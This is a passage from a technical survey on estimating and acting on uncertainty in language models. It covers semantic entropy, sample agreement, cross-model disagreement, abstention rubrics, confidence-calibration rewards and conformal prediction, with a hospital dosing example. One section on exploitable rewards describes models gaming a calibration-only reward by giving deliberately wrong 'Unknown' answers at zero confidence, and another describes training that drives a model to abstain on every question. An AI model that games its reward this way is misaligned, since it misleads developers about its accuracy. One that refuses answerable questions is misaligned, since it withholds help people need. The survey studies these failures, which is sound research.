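A developer who wants a confidence score must convert entropy into one using graded answers. Entropy can also rank questions differently from self-consistency. For example, the even split has lower entropy than the split of 7, 2 and 1, even though its most common answers each have a smaller share.

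Grouping answers by meaning removes the uncertainty that comes only from wording. In the earlier example of four phrasings with probabilities 0.30, 0.28, 0.24 and 0.18, the entropy over phrasings is 1.37. The last three all mean eight hours, so the entropy over meanings is 0.61.

The grouping step can introduce errors. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when BSkyB's digital service launched, some samples gave 1 October 1998 and others only 1998. The method put these in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer. The question can help show which differences matter. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) trained a model to compare answers and found that also giving it the question raised average AUROC from 0.742 to 0.759.

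### Results on older and current models

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect confabulations, which they define as answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that a different random seed can change them. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D.

The tests covered trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google search queries and math word problems, using six LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral models. Over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for the same calculation without grouping, 0.698 for a version of the "True" method, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on hidden states. The discrete version of semantic entropy performed about as well as the full one.

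In a test on longer text, GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people, which were split into 150 factual claims. A model then wrote questions that each claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. A claim was marked as doubtful if the entropy of the answers, averaged over its questions, was high. This method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

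Semantic entropy has done much worse on a recent model. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on seven tasks, including finance and law questions, reading comprehension, and reading amounts from handwritten checks. The AUROC of standard semantic entropy ranged from 0.48 to 0.62, so on several tasks it was no better than chance. Across the four models in the study, between 39% and 99% of hallucinated answers, depending on the task, came from questions whose samples all fell into one group, which gives a semantic entropy of zero.

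Part of this failure comes from how the study grouped answers. It converted each answer to a list of numbers (an embedding) and grouped answers whose embeddings were similar enough, rather than testing for entailment. A check for $170 and one for $110 can have nearly identical embeddings. A score that used the degree of similarity between answers, without forming groups, raised AUROC from 0.50 to 0.77 on the checks and from 0.49 to 0.75 on financial summaries, but it reached only 0.54 on finance and law questions.

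### When a model repeats its mistake

Repeated sampling estimates how a model spreads its probability over answers, but it doesn't check those answers against an outside source. If a model puts 95% of its probability on a wrong dose, there is about a 60% chance that ten samples will all give that dose. Taking a thousand samples would measure the 95% more precisely but would not show that the dose is wrong.

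*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzes 265,000 answers that 53 computer science students collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 samples per question in each run. On GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of runs, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those runs. GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller model with slightly higher overall accuracy (52% against 48%), reached that level of agreement in only 62% of runs on the same questions, and its majority answer was wrong in 36% of those high-agreement runs.

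More agreement still went with more correct answers for every model and prompt Ding compared, but the rank correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59. The students wrote their own prompts, which adds noise, but in a repeat with a fixed prompt and 48 questions, GPT-4.1's answers again agreed with each other more than the mini model's did, at equal accuracy. The questions are hard and GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so the 48% is not an estimate for current models on ordinary questions. It does show that a system can't safely release an answer just because most samples agree. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) likewise describes agreement as "graded evidence, not certification".

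Voting over repeated answers can help even when a model makes few errors. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested self-consistency with five samples on the US law school admission test. On an official test of 77 questions, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored 97.4% with or without voting, because they gave the same wrong answers in every sample. On a larger set of 1,037 questions, voting raised GPT-5's accuracy from 97.3% to 99.0%. The paper calls this effect negligible, but voting cut the number of errors from about 28 to about 10, a reduction that would matter in a hospital.

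Raising the temperature makes samples more varied but doesn't reliably expose mistakes. Pawar and colleagues trained classifiers on both semantic and token-probability signals. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1.2 increased the classifiers' average AUROC from 0.634 to 0.706 on questions that combine several facts, but reduced it from 0.700 to 0.461 on ambiguous questions.

### Agreement between different models

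A different model may not share the mistake. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, compare a model's answers with one another and with those of other models. Let $\bar s_{\text{own}}$ be the average similarity between the model's own answers, on a scale where 1 means identical, and $\bar s_{\text{cross}}$ their average similarity to answers from the whole set of models. Then

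$$\underbrace{1 - \bar s_{\text{cross}}}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{1 - \bar s_{\text{own}}}_{\text{within the model}} + \underbrace{\bar s_{\text{own}} - \bar s_{\text{cross}}}_{\text{between models}}$$

If the assistant always gives the same dose, the uncertainty within the model is 0. But if its answers have an average similarity of only 0.4 to those of the set, the total uncertainty is 0.6, which self-consistency would miss.

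The study used five models from different developers, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on ten tasks. It compared two answers from each of the five models with ten answers from one, to keep the number of samples equal. Total uncertainty had a higher average AUROC on every task, with gains of 0.13 to 0.15 on translation and two kinds of question answering. On SimpleQA, AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The between-model part of this measure helped most when a model's own answers agreed closely.

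The practical gain was smaller when the system answered most questions. When it withheld the least certain 10% of its answers, accuracy on the rest rose from 64.9% to 66.9% on one set of questions but fell slightly on several others, including grade-school math.

Models also share mistakes, because their developers train them on much of the same text. Suppose two dosing assistants each give a wrong dose on 1% of questions. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.01% of questions. If a fifth of each assistant's errors come from the same outdated web page, both give the same wrong dose on at least 0.2% of questions, 20 times as often. In an exploratory check, Ding found that GPT models and two smaller Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge that shared training data can make their method underestimate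 uncertainty.

### Questions with several right answers

Sampled answers can disagree even when all of them are correct. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two medical questions. A model should always answer insulin when asked which hormone a person with type 1 diabetes lacks, but it could correctly name metformin, a sulfonylurea or several other drugs when asked which medication to take for type 2 diabetes.

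Let $p^*$ be the true distribution over answers and $p$ the model's distribution. Tomov and colleagues split the total uncertainty, measured by cross-entropy, into two parts:

$$\text{CE}(p^*, p) = \underbrace{H(p^*)}_{\text{irreducible}} + \underbrace{\text{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p)}_{\text{knowledge}}$$

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the model's distribution matches the true one. If only one answer is right, the first term is zero and the second is $-\ln p(\text{right answer})$. High entropy then guarantees knowledge uncertainty, because a model that spreads its probability widely can't put much of it on the right answer. Low entropy usually means that the model knows the answer, if its average loss is small. This is why semantic entropy can do well on trivia.

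The guarantee no longer holds when a question has several right answers. Suppose a model divides its probability evenly among three drugs. Its knowledge uncertainty is zero if all three are equally good answers, but $\ln 3$ (about 1.10) if only one is right. The model's answer distribution is the same in both cases, so no calculation from it alone can distinguish them. Tomov and colleagues prove this for any answer distribution.

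To test the effect, they needed questions with known answer distributions. They took two existing sets, MAQA and AmbigQA, and estimated $p^*$ from how often English Wikipedia states each answer. For "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", this gave 35% for heat, 36% for fuel and 29% for oxygen. They then measured how often each method ranked the question with more knowledge uncertainty above the one with less, where 0.5 is chance:

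| Method | TriviaQA (one right answer) | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

The ranges cover six models. Probes on hidden states also did poorly on the two ambiguous sets. For the most ambiguous questions, many methods ranked in the wrong direction. Wikipedia's frequencies are a debatable standard because a model that names only heat makes no factual error but still counts as lacking knowledge. But the theoretical result doesn't depend on how the true distribution is measured.

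*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that questions with several valid answers inflate uncertainty scores, whereas underspecified questions lower them because the model settles on one interpretation. *MAQA* (2024), which introduced the multi-answer question set used in that study, found that AUROC fell more on questions with several answers than on ambiguously worded ones. If a nurse asks for a dose without giving the patient's age, the assistant may output the adult dose ten times out of ten. That agreement would hide the need to ask for the age.

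### Separating the two kinds of uncertainty

For vague questions, *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) generates several clarified versions of the question and compares the answers. If version $m$ gives the distribution $p_m$, and $\bar p$ is the average over all $M$ versions, then

$$H(\bar p) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{within versions}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \text{KL}(p_m \,\|\, \bar p)}_{\text{between versions}}$$

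Suppose the clarified questions specify an adult or a newborn. If the assistant always outputs 500 mg for the adult and 50 mg for the newborn, the entropy within versions is 0 and the entropy between them is 0.69. The uncertainty comes from the question, so the assistant should ask for the patient's age. If it outputs each dose half the time for both patients, all of the 0.69 is within versions, and clarification won't help. This method can't help with the diabetes medications, where several answers remain right however precise the question is.

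Bayesian methods use the same formula, but they vary the model's parameters instead of the question, so the two terms swap meanings. Disagreement between versions of the model indicates a lack of knowledge, and the average entropy of their individual predictions indicates irreducible uncertainty. Full Bayesian inference takes too much computation for large language models, so researchers usually vary only adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a fixed model. Laplace-LoRA fits a normal distribution around one trained adapter's weights, while an ensemble consists of several adapters trained separately.

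The separation can still fail when a question has several good answers. If five drugs are equally good answers and each of five versions of a model assigns probability 1 to a different one, their disagreement is at its maximum, $\ln 5$, even though the average of their predictions is exactly right.

Averaging also hides whether the versions agree. Five versions that each name a different drug have the same average as five that all divide their probability evenly among those five drugs. Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, therefore keep the whole set of distributions, known as a credal set. An answer's lower and upper probabilities are the smallest and largest values that any version assigns to it. The system gives a single answer only if that answer's lower probability exceeds every alternative's upper probability.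 Otherwise it offers all the answers that no other answer beats in this way.

For example, suppose three adapters assign probabilities of 0.62, 0.70 and 0.80 to a 40 mg dose, and 0.30, 0.25 and 0.12 to a 60 mg dose. The system answers 40 mg because the lowest probability for 40 mg (0.62) exceeds the highest for 60 mg (0.30). If the first adapter instead assigned 0.35 to 40 mg and 0.55 to 60 mg, the ranges would overlap and the system would offer both doses.

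On multiple-choice questions, this system gave a single answer to 73–91% of questions, with an accuracy of 89–98%. When the researchers corrupted the supporting text, the share of questions that received a single answer fell from 87–92% to 65–71%. On free-text questions with a supporting passage, the system's accuracy at a fixed answer rate was up to 19 percentage points higher than that of the comparison methods, which included semantic entropy and Laplace-LoRA.

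The basic rule has no confidence threshold, so it doesn't account for how harmful an error would be. It would release a dose whose lower probability is 0.45 if every alternative had an upper probability below 0.45. All the adapters also share the same underlying model, so they may share its mistakes.

### What the extra samples cost

Generating ten samples takes roughly ten times as much compute as generating one. Semantic entropy also needs 18 entailment checks if all ten answers have the same meaning and 90 if they all differ in meaning. Comparing answers from different models takes no more samples, but someone has to run or pay for several models.

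Ten samples also can't support very high confidence. A model that gives a different answer 10% of the time will still produce ten matching answers in 35% of cases.

Whether sampling several answers is worth the extra computation depends on the task. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) compared semantic entropy with the likelihood of a single answer for Llama 3.2 3B. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC on trivia (0.884 against 0.664) and biomedical questions (0.737 against 0.656), but about the same AUROC (0.688 against 0.690) on a medical question set where the model was right only 22% of the time. In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026), a score based on token entropies, which takes less computation, beat standard semantic entropy on six of eight question sets but beat discrete semantic entropy on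 only four.

Ou and colleagues compared 16 methods on small Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models that answered without reasoning first. Averaged over seven measures, two scores based on similarity between samples ranked best, followed by the probability of a single answer. The single-answer probability takes less compute, so a developer who can read token probabilities should test it on graded answers from the intended task before using repeated samples.

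Adaptive stopping draws samples one at a time and ends once they agree, which can reduce the number of samples needed, as *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) explains. The reduction is largest on questions where the model always gives the same answer, including those where it always makes the same mistake.

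## Training and testing models to abstain

The methods in the last two sections estimate confidence in a finished model's answers. Developers can also train a model to abstain or to state its confidence honestly. Under most current scoring, though, they have little reason to do so, because it lowers the scores people use to compare models.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

A typical benchmark gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model's best guess is correct with probability $p$, guessing earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns none. The penalty $L$ for an error is 0, so the confidence threshold is also 0. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining never gives the highest expected score under such grading, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. If one of finitely many candidates is correct, at least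 one must have a positive probability of being correct, so guessing that candidate has a higher expected score than abstaining.

In the earlier birthday example, always guessing raised accuracy only from 80% to 80.05% and made nearly 20% of the answers wrong, but that small gain is enough to rank first. Developers choose training data and methods partly by such scores, so they can end up favoring guessing without intending to.

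Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four popular leaderboards in mid-2025 to find out how common this grading is. Nine gave essentially no credit for abstaining. These included the multiple-choice tests MMLU-Pro and GPQA, the programming test SWE-bench, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. The exception was WildBench, in which language models grade replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Even there, "I don't know" might be graded as unhelpful and earn 3 or 4 points, while a fair reply containing hallucinations earns 5 or 6.

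The survey covers only headline benchmarks, and some less prominent tests give credit for abstaining. The paper argues that adding more of those tests won't be enough while the main benchmarks reward guessing.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Graders have long been able to subtract points for errors, but they usually don't tell the model about the penalty. Kalai and colleagues propose open rubrics, which put the scoring rule in the question. A rubric might give 1 point for a correct answer, 0.75 for an abstention and 0 for an error. A model should then answer only if its probability of being correct exceeds 0.75.

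This is the earlier penalty rule on a different scale. If an abstention earns $t$ points, subtracting $t$ from every score and dividing by $1-t$ gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and $-t/(1-t) = -L$ for an error. A reward of 0.75 for abstaining therefore has the same effect as a penalty of 3 for an error. When $t=0$, the rubric tells the model to make its best guess.

Open rubrics help separate what a model can answer from how readily it guesses. In the earlier SimpleQA comparison, GPT-5-mini abstained far more often than o4-mini and had lower accuracy. When the prompt stated that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini abstained on 1.5% of questions. Its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, above o4-mini's 20.2%, but its error rate rose from 20.8% to 76.7%.

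### The SimpleQA experiment

In their *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a simple method for reducing errors. They gave all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice, then judged whether its two answers were consistent. The system output the first answer if they were and abstained if they weren't.

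The researchers first asked the questions without a rubric, then with rubrics equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. Each cell below gives the average score without the check, followed by the score with it:

| Model | Accuracy, no rubric | Penalty 1, no rubric | Penalty 0, open rubric | Penalty 1, open rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
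| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered ordinary accuracy in all four models, because it sometimes withheld a correct answer. The first two columns also show how many errors it removed, since the score at penalty 1 is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. GPT-5's errors fell from 44% of questions to 14%, while its correct answers fell by 7 percentage points. Gemini 3 Pro's errors fell from 28% to 9%, while its correct answers fell by 10 points. A leaderboard that reports only accuracy would show only the drop in correct answers.

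With open rubrics, the scores improved at every penalty. But at penalties of 3 and 9, every model without the check scored below 0, which is what a system earns by always abstaining. If $c$ is the share of correct answers and $w$ the share of wrong ones, then

$$c - Lw < 0 \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \frac{c}{c+w} < \frac{L}{1+L}$$

A negative score at penalty 9 means that fewer than 90% of the models' answers were correct, although the rubric called for an answer only when that answer's chance of being correct was above 90%. In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but they still didn't abstain enough.

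The experiment supports penalizing errors more clearly than it supports stating the penalty. The second column shows that a penalty favors the check even when the question doesn't mention the penalty. An open rubric makes the biggest difference at penalty 0, where the check no longer appears to reduce accuracy. But abstaining is pointless at that penalty, so the researchers replaced the check with a prompt that picked the better of the two answers. The gains of 0.01 to 0.02 come from this selection, not from abstention.

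Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a penalty or threshold in real prompts. A nurse who asks for a dose, for example, won't say how heavily to penalize a wrong answer. Tests without a rubric are therefore closer to ordinary use, and they could also measure whether a model can judge how serious an error would be. Grading answers only as correct, wrong or abstained also leaves no category for hedged answers such as "I would guess 40 mg".

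Stating the penalty had much less effect in a second study. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested 11 leading models on grade-school math problems, medical exam questions and graduate-level science questions, with stated penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions, and their error rates stayed nearly flat as the penalty rose. The two studies used different questions, prompts and models, and it is unclear which difference explains the gap in results. In both, the models abstained too little when the penalty was high.

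### Rewarding honest confidence

Reinforcement learning has a model generate answers, gives each a reward, and makes highly rewarded ones more likely. The usual reward for reasoning tasks is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, which creates the same incentive to guess as an accuracy benchmark.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence $q$ with its answer and subtract the Brier score from the usual reward:

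$$R = \text{correct} - (q - \text{correct})^2$$

Here "correct" is 1 or 0. A correct answer earns $1-(1-q)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-q^2$. If the answer is correct with probability $p$, the expected reward is

$$p\big[1-(1-q)^2\big] - (1-p)q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The expected reward is greatest when the model's stated confidence $q$ equals $p$, its true chance of being correct. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which increases with $p$, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Suppose a 40 mg dose is correct with probability 0.7 and a 60 mg dose with probability 0.2. If the model states these probabilities as its confidence, the expected rewards are 0.49 for the 40 mg dose and 0.04 for the 60 mg dose. Stating 0.95 for the 40 mg dose lowers its expected reward to about 0.43.

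This reward equals 1 minus the ECUAS₁ score described earlier, which gives equal weight to every confidence threshold. Training on $R$ therefore prepares the model for any penalty stated in an open rubric.

### Rewards that a model can exploit

The balance between the two parts of the reward matters. If the reward is only the negative Brier score, a model that reports its honest confidence $p$ has an expected reward of $-p(1-p)$. A deliberately wrong answer with confidence 0 earns 0, which is more than an honest attempt earns on average whenever the model is uncertain.

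In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on the Brier score or the logarithmic score alone reduced its accuracy to almost zero on all four datasets.

If the Brier score has weight $k$, the expected reward with honest confidence is $p - k\,p(1-p)$. This increases with $p$ over the whole range only if $k$ is at most 1, and Damani and colleagues use $k = 1$, the largest weight that meets this condition. With $k = 2$, an honest attempt at a question with $p = 0.3$ earns $-0.12$ on average, so a deliberately wrong answer with confidence 0, which earns 0, is again the better choice.

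Doubling the weight reduced accuracy by different amounts on different datasets. Tan and colleagues tested it on questions about supplied passages, some of which they had removed. Accuracy was 53.0% on the easy questions and 9.6% on the hard ones, compared with 62.7% and 21.0% after training for correctness alone. Accuracy fell to almost zero on one set of math problems but hardly changed on another. Some of the model's outputs were just "Unknown" with confidence 0, which a developer checking only calibration would have found acceptable.

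Even the safe version gives a model little incentive to distinguish between very high confidence levels. Stating 0.999 when the true probability is 0.99 lowers the expected reward by only $(0.009)^2$, or 0.00008. Tan and colleagues tested an alternative that gives $q$ for a correct answer and $q + \ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. Under this alternative, the same overstatement lowers the expected reward by 0.014, about 170 times as much. The expected reward is still highest when $q=p$, and accuracy stayed within three percentage points of ordinary training on three datasets. On the fourth, a set of difficult math problems, accuracy on the easiest group fell from 53% to 33%.

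### Results on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two passages. They removed one or both passages from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked information it needed. They then tested it on six other datasets covering trivia, math, common sense and science:

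| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on other tasks | ECE on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None after pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Rewarding honest confidence nearly eliminated the calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. It also improved discrimination, raising AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69 on HotpotQA and from 0.50 to 0.68 on the other tasks. Most of the improvement came from the reward. Prompting the model trained for correctness to analyze its uncertainty before stating a confidence reduced ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the model trained with the new reward had an ECE of 0.09 even without this analysis.

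The advantage over other methods was smaller in math. Training on math problems with the new reward gave an ECE of 0.10. A separate language model trained to predict which answers were correct had the same ECE and a higher AUROC (0.78 against 0.67), but it worked less well on other subjects, and using it requires running two large models.

Calibration transferred only in part. An ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar tasks is much better than 0.46, but a hospital couldn't treat the model's stated confidence as a probability. On these tasks, the model sometimes stated high confidence in several answers that could not all be true. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) also shows a decline on new tasks. A model trained with a Brier-based reward on trivia and general-knowledge questions had an ECE of 0.157 on those questions and 0.333 on grade-school math. Its AUROC was 0.834 on the former and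 0.669 on the latter.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested transfer in the other direction. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on math problems with the same reward that Damani and colleagues used. On the 2024 AIME, a US math competition, the model had a smoothed ECE of 0.032, compared with 0.223 after training for correctness alone, and its accuracy was slightly higher.

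On SimpleQA, the math training reduced the smoothed ECE from 0.821 to 0.459 and raised AUROC from 0.561 to 0.704. Wu and colleagues conclude that a model can learn calibration independently of factual knowledge. The AUROC supports this to some extent, because the model ranked its answers better in a subject it had not trained on. The remaining calibration error does not support it, because the model answered only 5.8% of these questions correctly and, if the error is nearly all overconfidence, its average confidence was about 52%. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, the system could release many wrong answers.

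*RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by also using the confidence that a model expresses in its reasoning steps.

### Too much abstention

Another approach is to train the model to abstain directly. Mohamadi and colleagues give a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and $-L$ for an error, with a fixed penalty for each model. They trained versions of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition math problems. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the shares of correct and wrong answers:

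| Penalty in training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score at penalty 1 | Score at penalty 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% | 0.77 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.75% | 34.4% | 0.60 | 0.35 |

A penalty of 1 nearly halved the errors and reduced correct answers by only one percentage point. Raising the penalty to 10 reduced errors by another 3.5 points, but it also reduced correct answers by 24.7 points, or about seven for each error avoided. That tradeoff is worthwhile if an error does ten times as much harm as a correct answer does good, but not if the two are equal. Even the most cautious model was wrong on 4.2% of the answers it gave, far above the hospitals' target.

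A very high penalty for wrong answers can stop a model from answering at all. In tests on logic puzzles, a smaller model trained with a penalty of 20 abstained on every question. At a penalty of 10, abstentions on easy puzzles rose to 97% early in training and later fell to about 10%. The collapse probably happens because a model learns only from the outputs it tries. If most early answers are wrong, abstaining gets a higher reward than answering, and once the model always abstains, it gets no rewards for correct answers that would lead it to answer again.

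The dosing assistant would make no errors if it abstained on every question, so its error rate can't show whether it abstains too often. Wu and colleagues propose a check that uses the withheld answers. At threshold $t$, the share of correct answers should be at least $t$ among those the system gives and below $t$ among those it withholds. Suppose the assistant withholds 200 answers at a threshold of 0.9, and a pharmacist finds that 190 of them (95%) were correct. The assistant is then too cautious. By this measure, several leading models that stated their confidence when asked withheld too many answers at fairly low thresholds, although they were overconfident at high ones.

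Repeating a question after a model abstains can recover some withheld answers, but it also adds errors. Mohamadi and colleagues asked a model trained on logic puzzles the same question up to 64 times, stopping at the first attempt that was not an abstention. Correct answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5% and abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%. The remainder, mostly wrong answers, rose from 3% to 7%. A nurse who keeps asking an assistant until it gives a dose would weaken the protection that abstention provides in the same way.

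### New subjects and changing stakes

Training models to abstain has carried over between similar tests. Mohamadi and colleagues found the same trade-off between errors and abstentions when they trained on one set of medical exam questions and tested on another. But both sets are multiple-choice, so the result doesn't show that the training would work on nurses' free-text questions about real patients.

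It has proved harder to train one model to adapt to different stakes by abstaining more when the prompt states a higher penalty. Wu and colleagues tried this by drawing a new threshold between 0 and 1 for each question and stating it in the prompt. In preliminary tests, the model's abstention rate hardly responded to the threshold, and it abstained too often even when errors carried no penalty. The choice of thresholds may have contributed. If $t$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average of the penalty $t/(1-t)$ is infinite, so a model that ignores the stated threshold does best by always abstaining.

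Mohamadi and colleagues avoided extreme penalties by drawing them from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10. The resulting model abstained more at higher stated penalties, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 points across models trained separately for each penalty. A model trained at the average penalty of 3.6 did slightly better overall.

Stated confidence avoids this problem because a program can apply a different threshold to each type of question without retraining the model. However, in the math tests by Mohamadi and colleagues, a model trained to state confidence did as well as the specialized models when errors carried no penalty. It scored lower when errors were penalized, especially when the penalty was high. The hospitals could therefore get better results from a model trained for their own penalty, but they would need a new one whenever that penalty changed.

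## Guarantees from conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses graded cases to turn any confidence score, good or bad, into a set of answers guaranteed to contain a correct one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains a correct answer. A confidence threshold alone gives no guarantee about how many errors will pass it. The conformal guarantee holds for any model, but new cases must resemble the graded ones in a precise sense.

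### The algorithm

The most common version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Choose a nonconformity score, which is higher for less plausible answers. One example is 1 minus the model's probability for the answer.
2. Take $n$ calibration cases with known correct answers, and compute the score of the correct answer in each.
3. Choose $\alpha$, the share of cases in which the set may miss. Sort the $n$ scores and use the $k$-th smallest as the threshold, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ and the brackets mean rounding up.
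4. For a new question, offer every candidate answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

With $n = 500$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$ is 450.9, so the threshold is the 451st smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the dosing assistant offers every dose with a probability of at least 0.15. If it gives four doses probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.04, it offers the first two. If it gives one dose a probability of 0.97, it offers only that dose.

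The proof rests on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 500 calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. This holds if all 501 come independently from the same source. The score of the new case's correct answer is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 501, ignoring ties. The set contains that answer exactly when the rank is 451 or lower, so

$$\Pr(\text{covered}) = \frac{k}{n+1} = \frac{451}{501} = 90.02\%$$

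The coverage guarantee does not depend on the quality of the score. If the assistant scored doses at random, it would still reach 90% coverage, but only by offering about 90% of all candidate doses.

The same formula limits how small $\alpha$ can be. If $\alpha$ is below $1/501$, then $k$ is 501, but there are only 500 scores. The only threshold that keeps the guarantee is infinite, so the assistant must offer every possible dose. A miss rate of 1 in 1,000 needs at least 999 calibration cases, and the hospitals' target of 1 in 10,000 needs at least 9,999. With only that many cases, the threshold is the largest score, so one unusual case can make the sets very large.

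The 90% coverage is also an average over possible calibration sets, but a hospital calibrates once and keeps the resulting threshold. With 500 calibration cases, coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points, so a hospital's actual coverage could by chance be 88%.

### Sets of sampled answers

A program can score every option on a multiple-choice test, but it can't score every possible sentence, so Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023) build the prediction set by sampling in *Conformal Language Modeling*. Their system draws one answer at a time and discards it if its probability is too low or it is too similar to an answer already in the set. The system stops when a score for the whole set is high enough, or after 20 samples.

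This procedure has three thresholds, and the calibration data must show that a combination of them is safe. Let $\epsilon$ be the allowed miss rate. If a combination misses on $m$ of the $n$ calibration cases, the system computes how likely so few misses would be if the true rate were $\epsilon$:

$$p = \Pr\big(\text{Binomial}(n, \epsilon) \le m\big)$$

For a single combination tested on 500 cases with $\epsilon = 0.1$, 38 misses give a $p$ of about 0.04, which is low enough to conclude at the 95% level that the true miss rate is at most 10%. Split conformal prediction would have tolerated 49 misses. The stricter limit protects a hospital with an unlucky calibration set, because the guarantee holds for at least 95% of calibration sets and not just on average over them. Testing many combinations requires a correction for multiple tests.

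Quach and colleagues tried the method on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions. Over 100 trials, the average miss rate never exceeded the target and was often close to it. Averaged over targets, the sets for trivia questions were less than half as large with stopping rules based on the answers' probabilities as with a fixed number of samples.

The guarantee depends on the grader that decides which outputs are acceptable. In the X-ray test, a report counted as acceptable if an automatic labeler found the same 14 findings in it as in a radiologist's report. A grader stricter than the true standard provably keeps the guarantee valid, but a more lenient one can break it. The reader must also choose among the outputs in a set. A nurse who receives "40 mg or 400 mg" knows that one of them is probably right, but still needs a pharmacist to determine which.

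### When no correct answer is ever sampled

Filtering can't recover an answer that the model never produced. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MiRD*, therefore split the miss rate into two parts. If $f$ is the probability that no sampled answer is correct, and $s$ is the probability that the filter removes every correct answer when there is one, then

$$\Pr(\text{miss}) = f + (1-f)\,s$$

They measured $f$ on 8,000 trivia questions, using a second model to judge whether an answer agreed with the reference:

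| Model | 5 samples | 10 samples | 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.8% | 13.8% | 10.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.9% | 5.6% | 4.5% |

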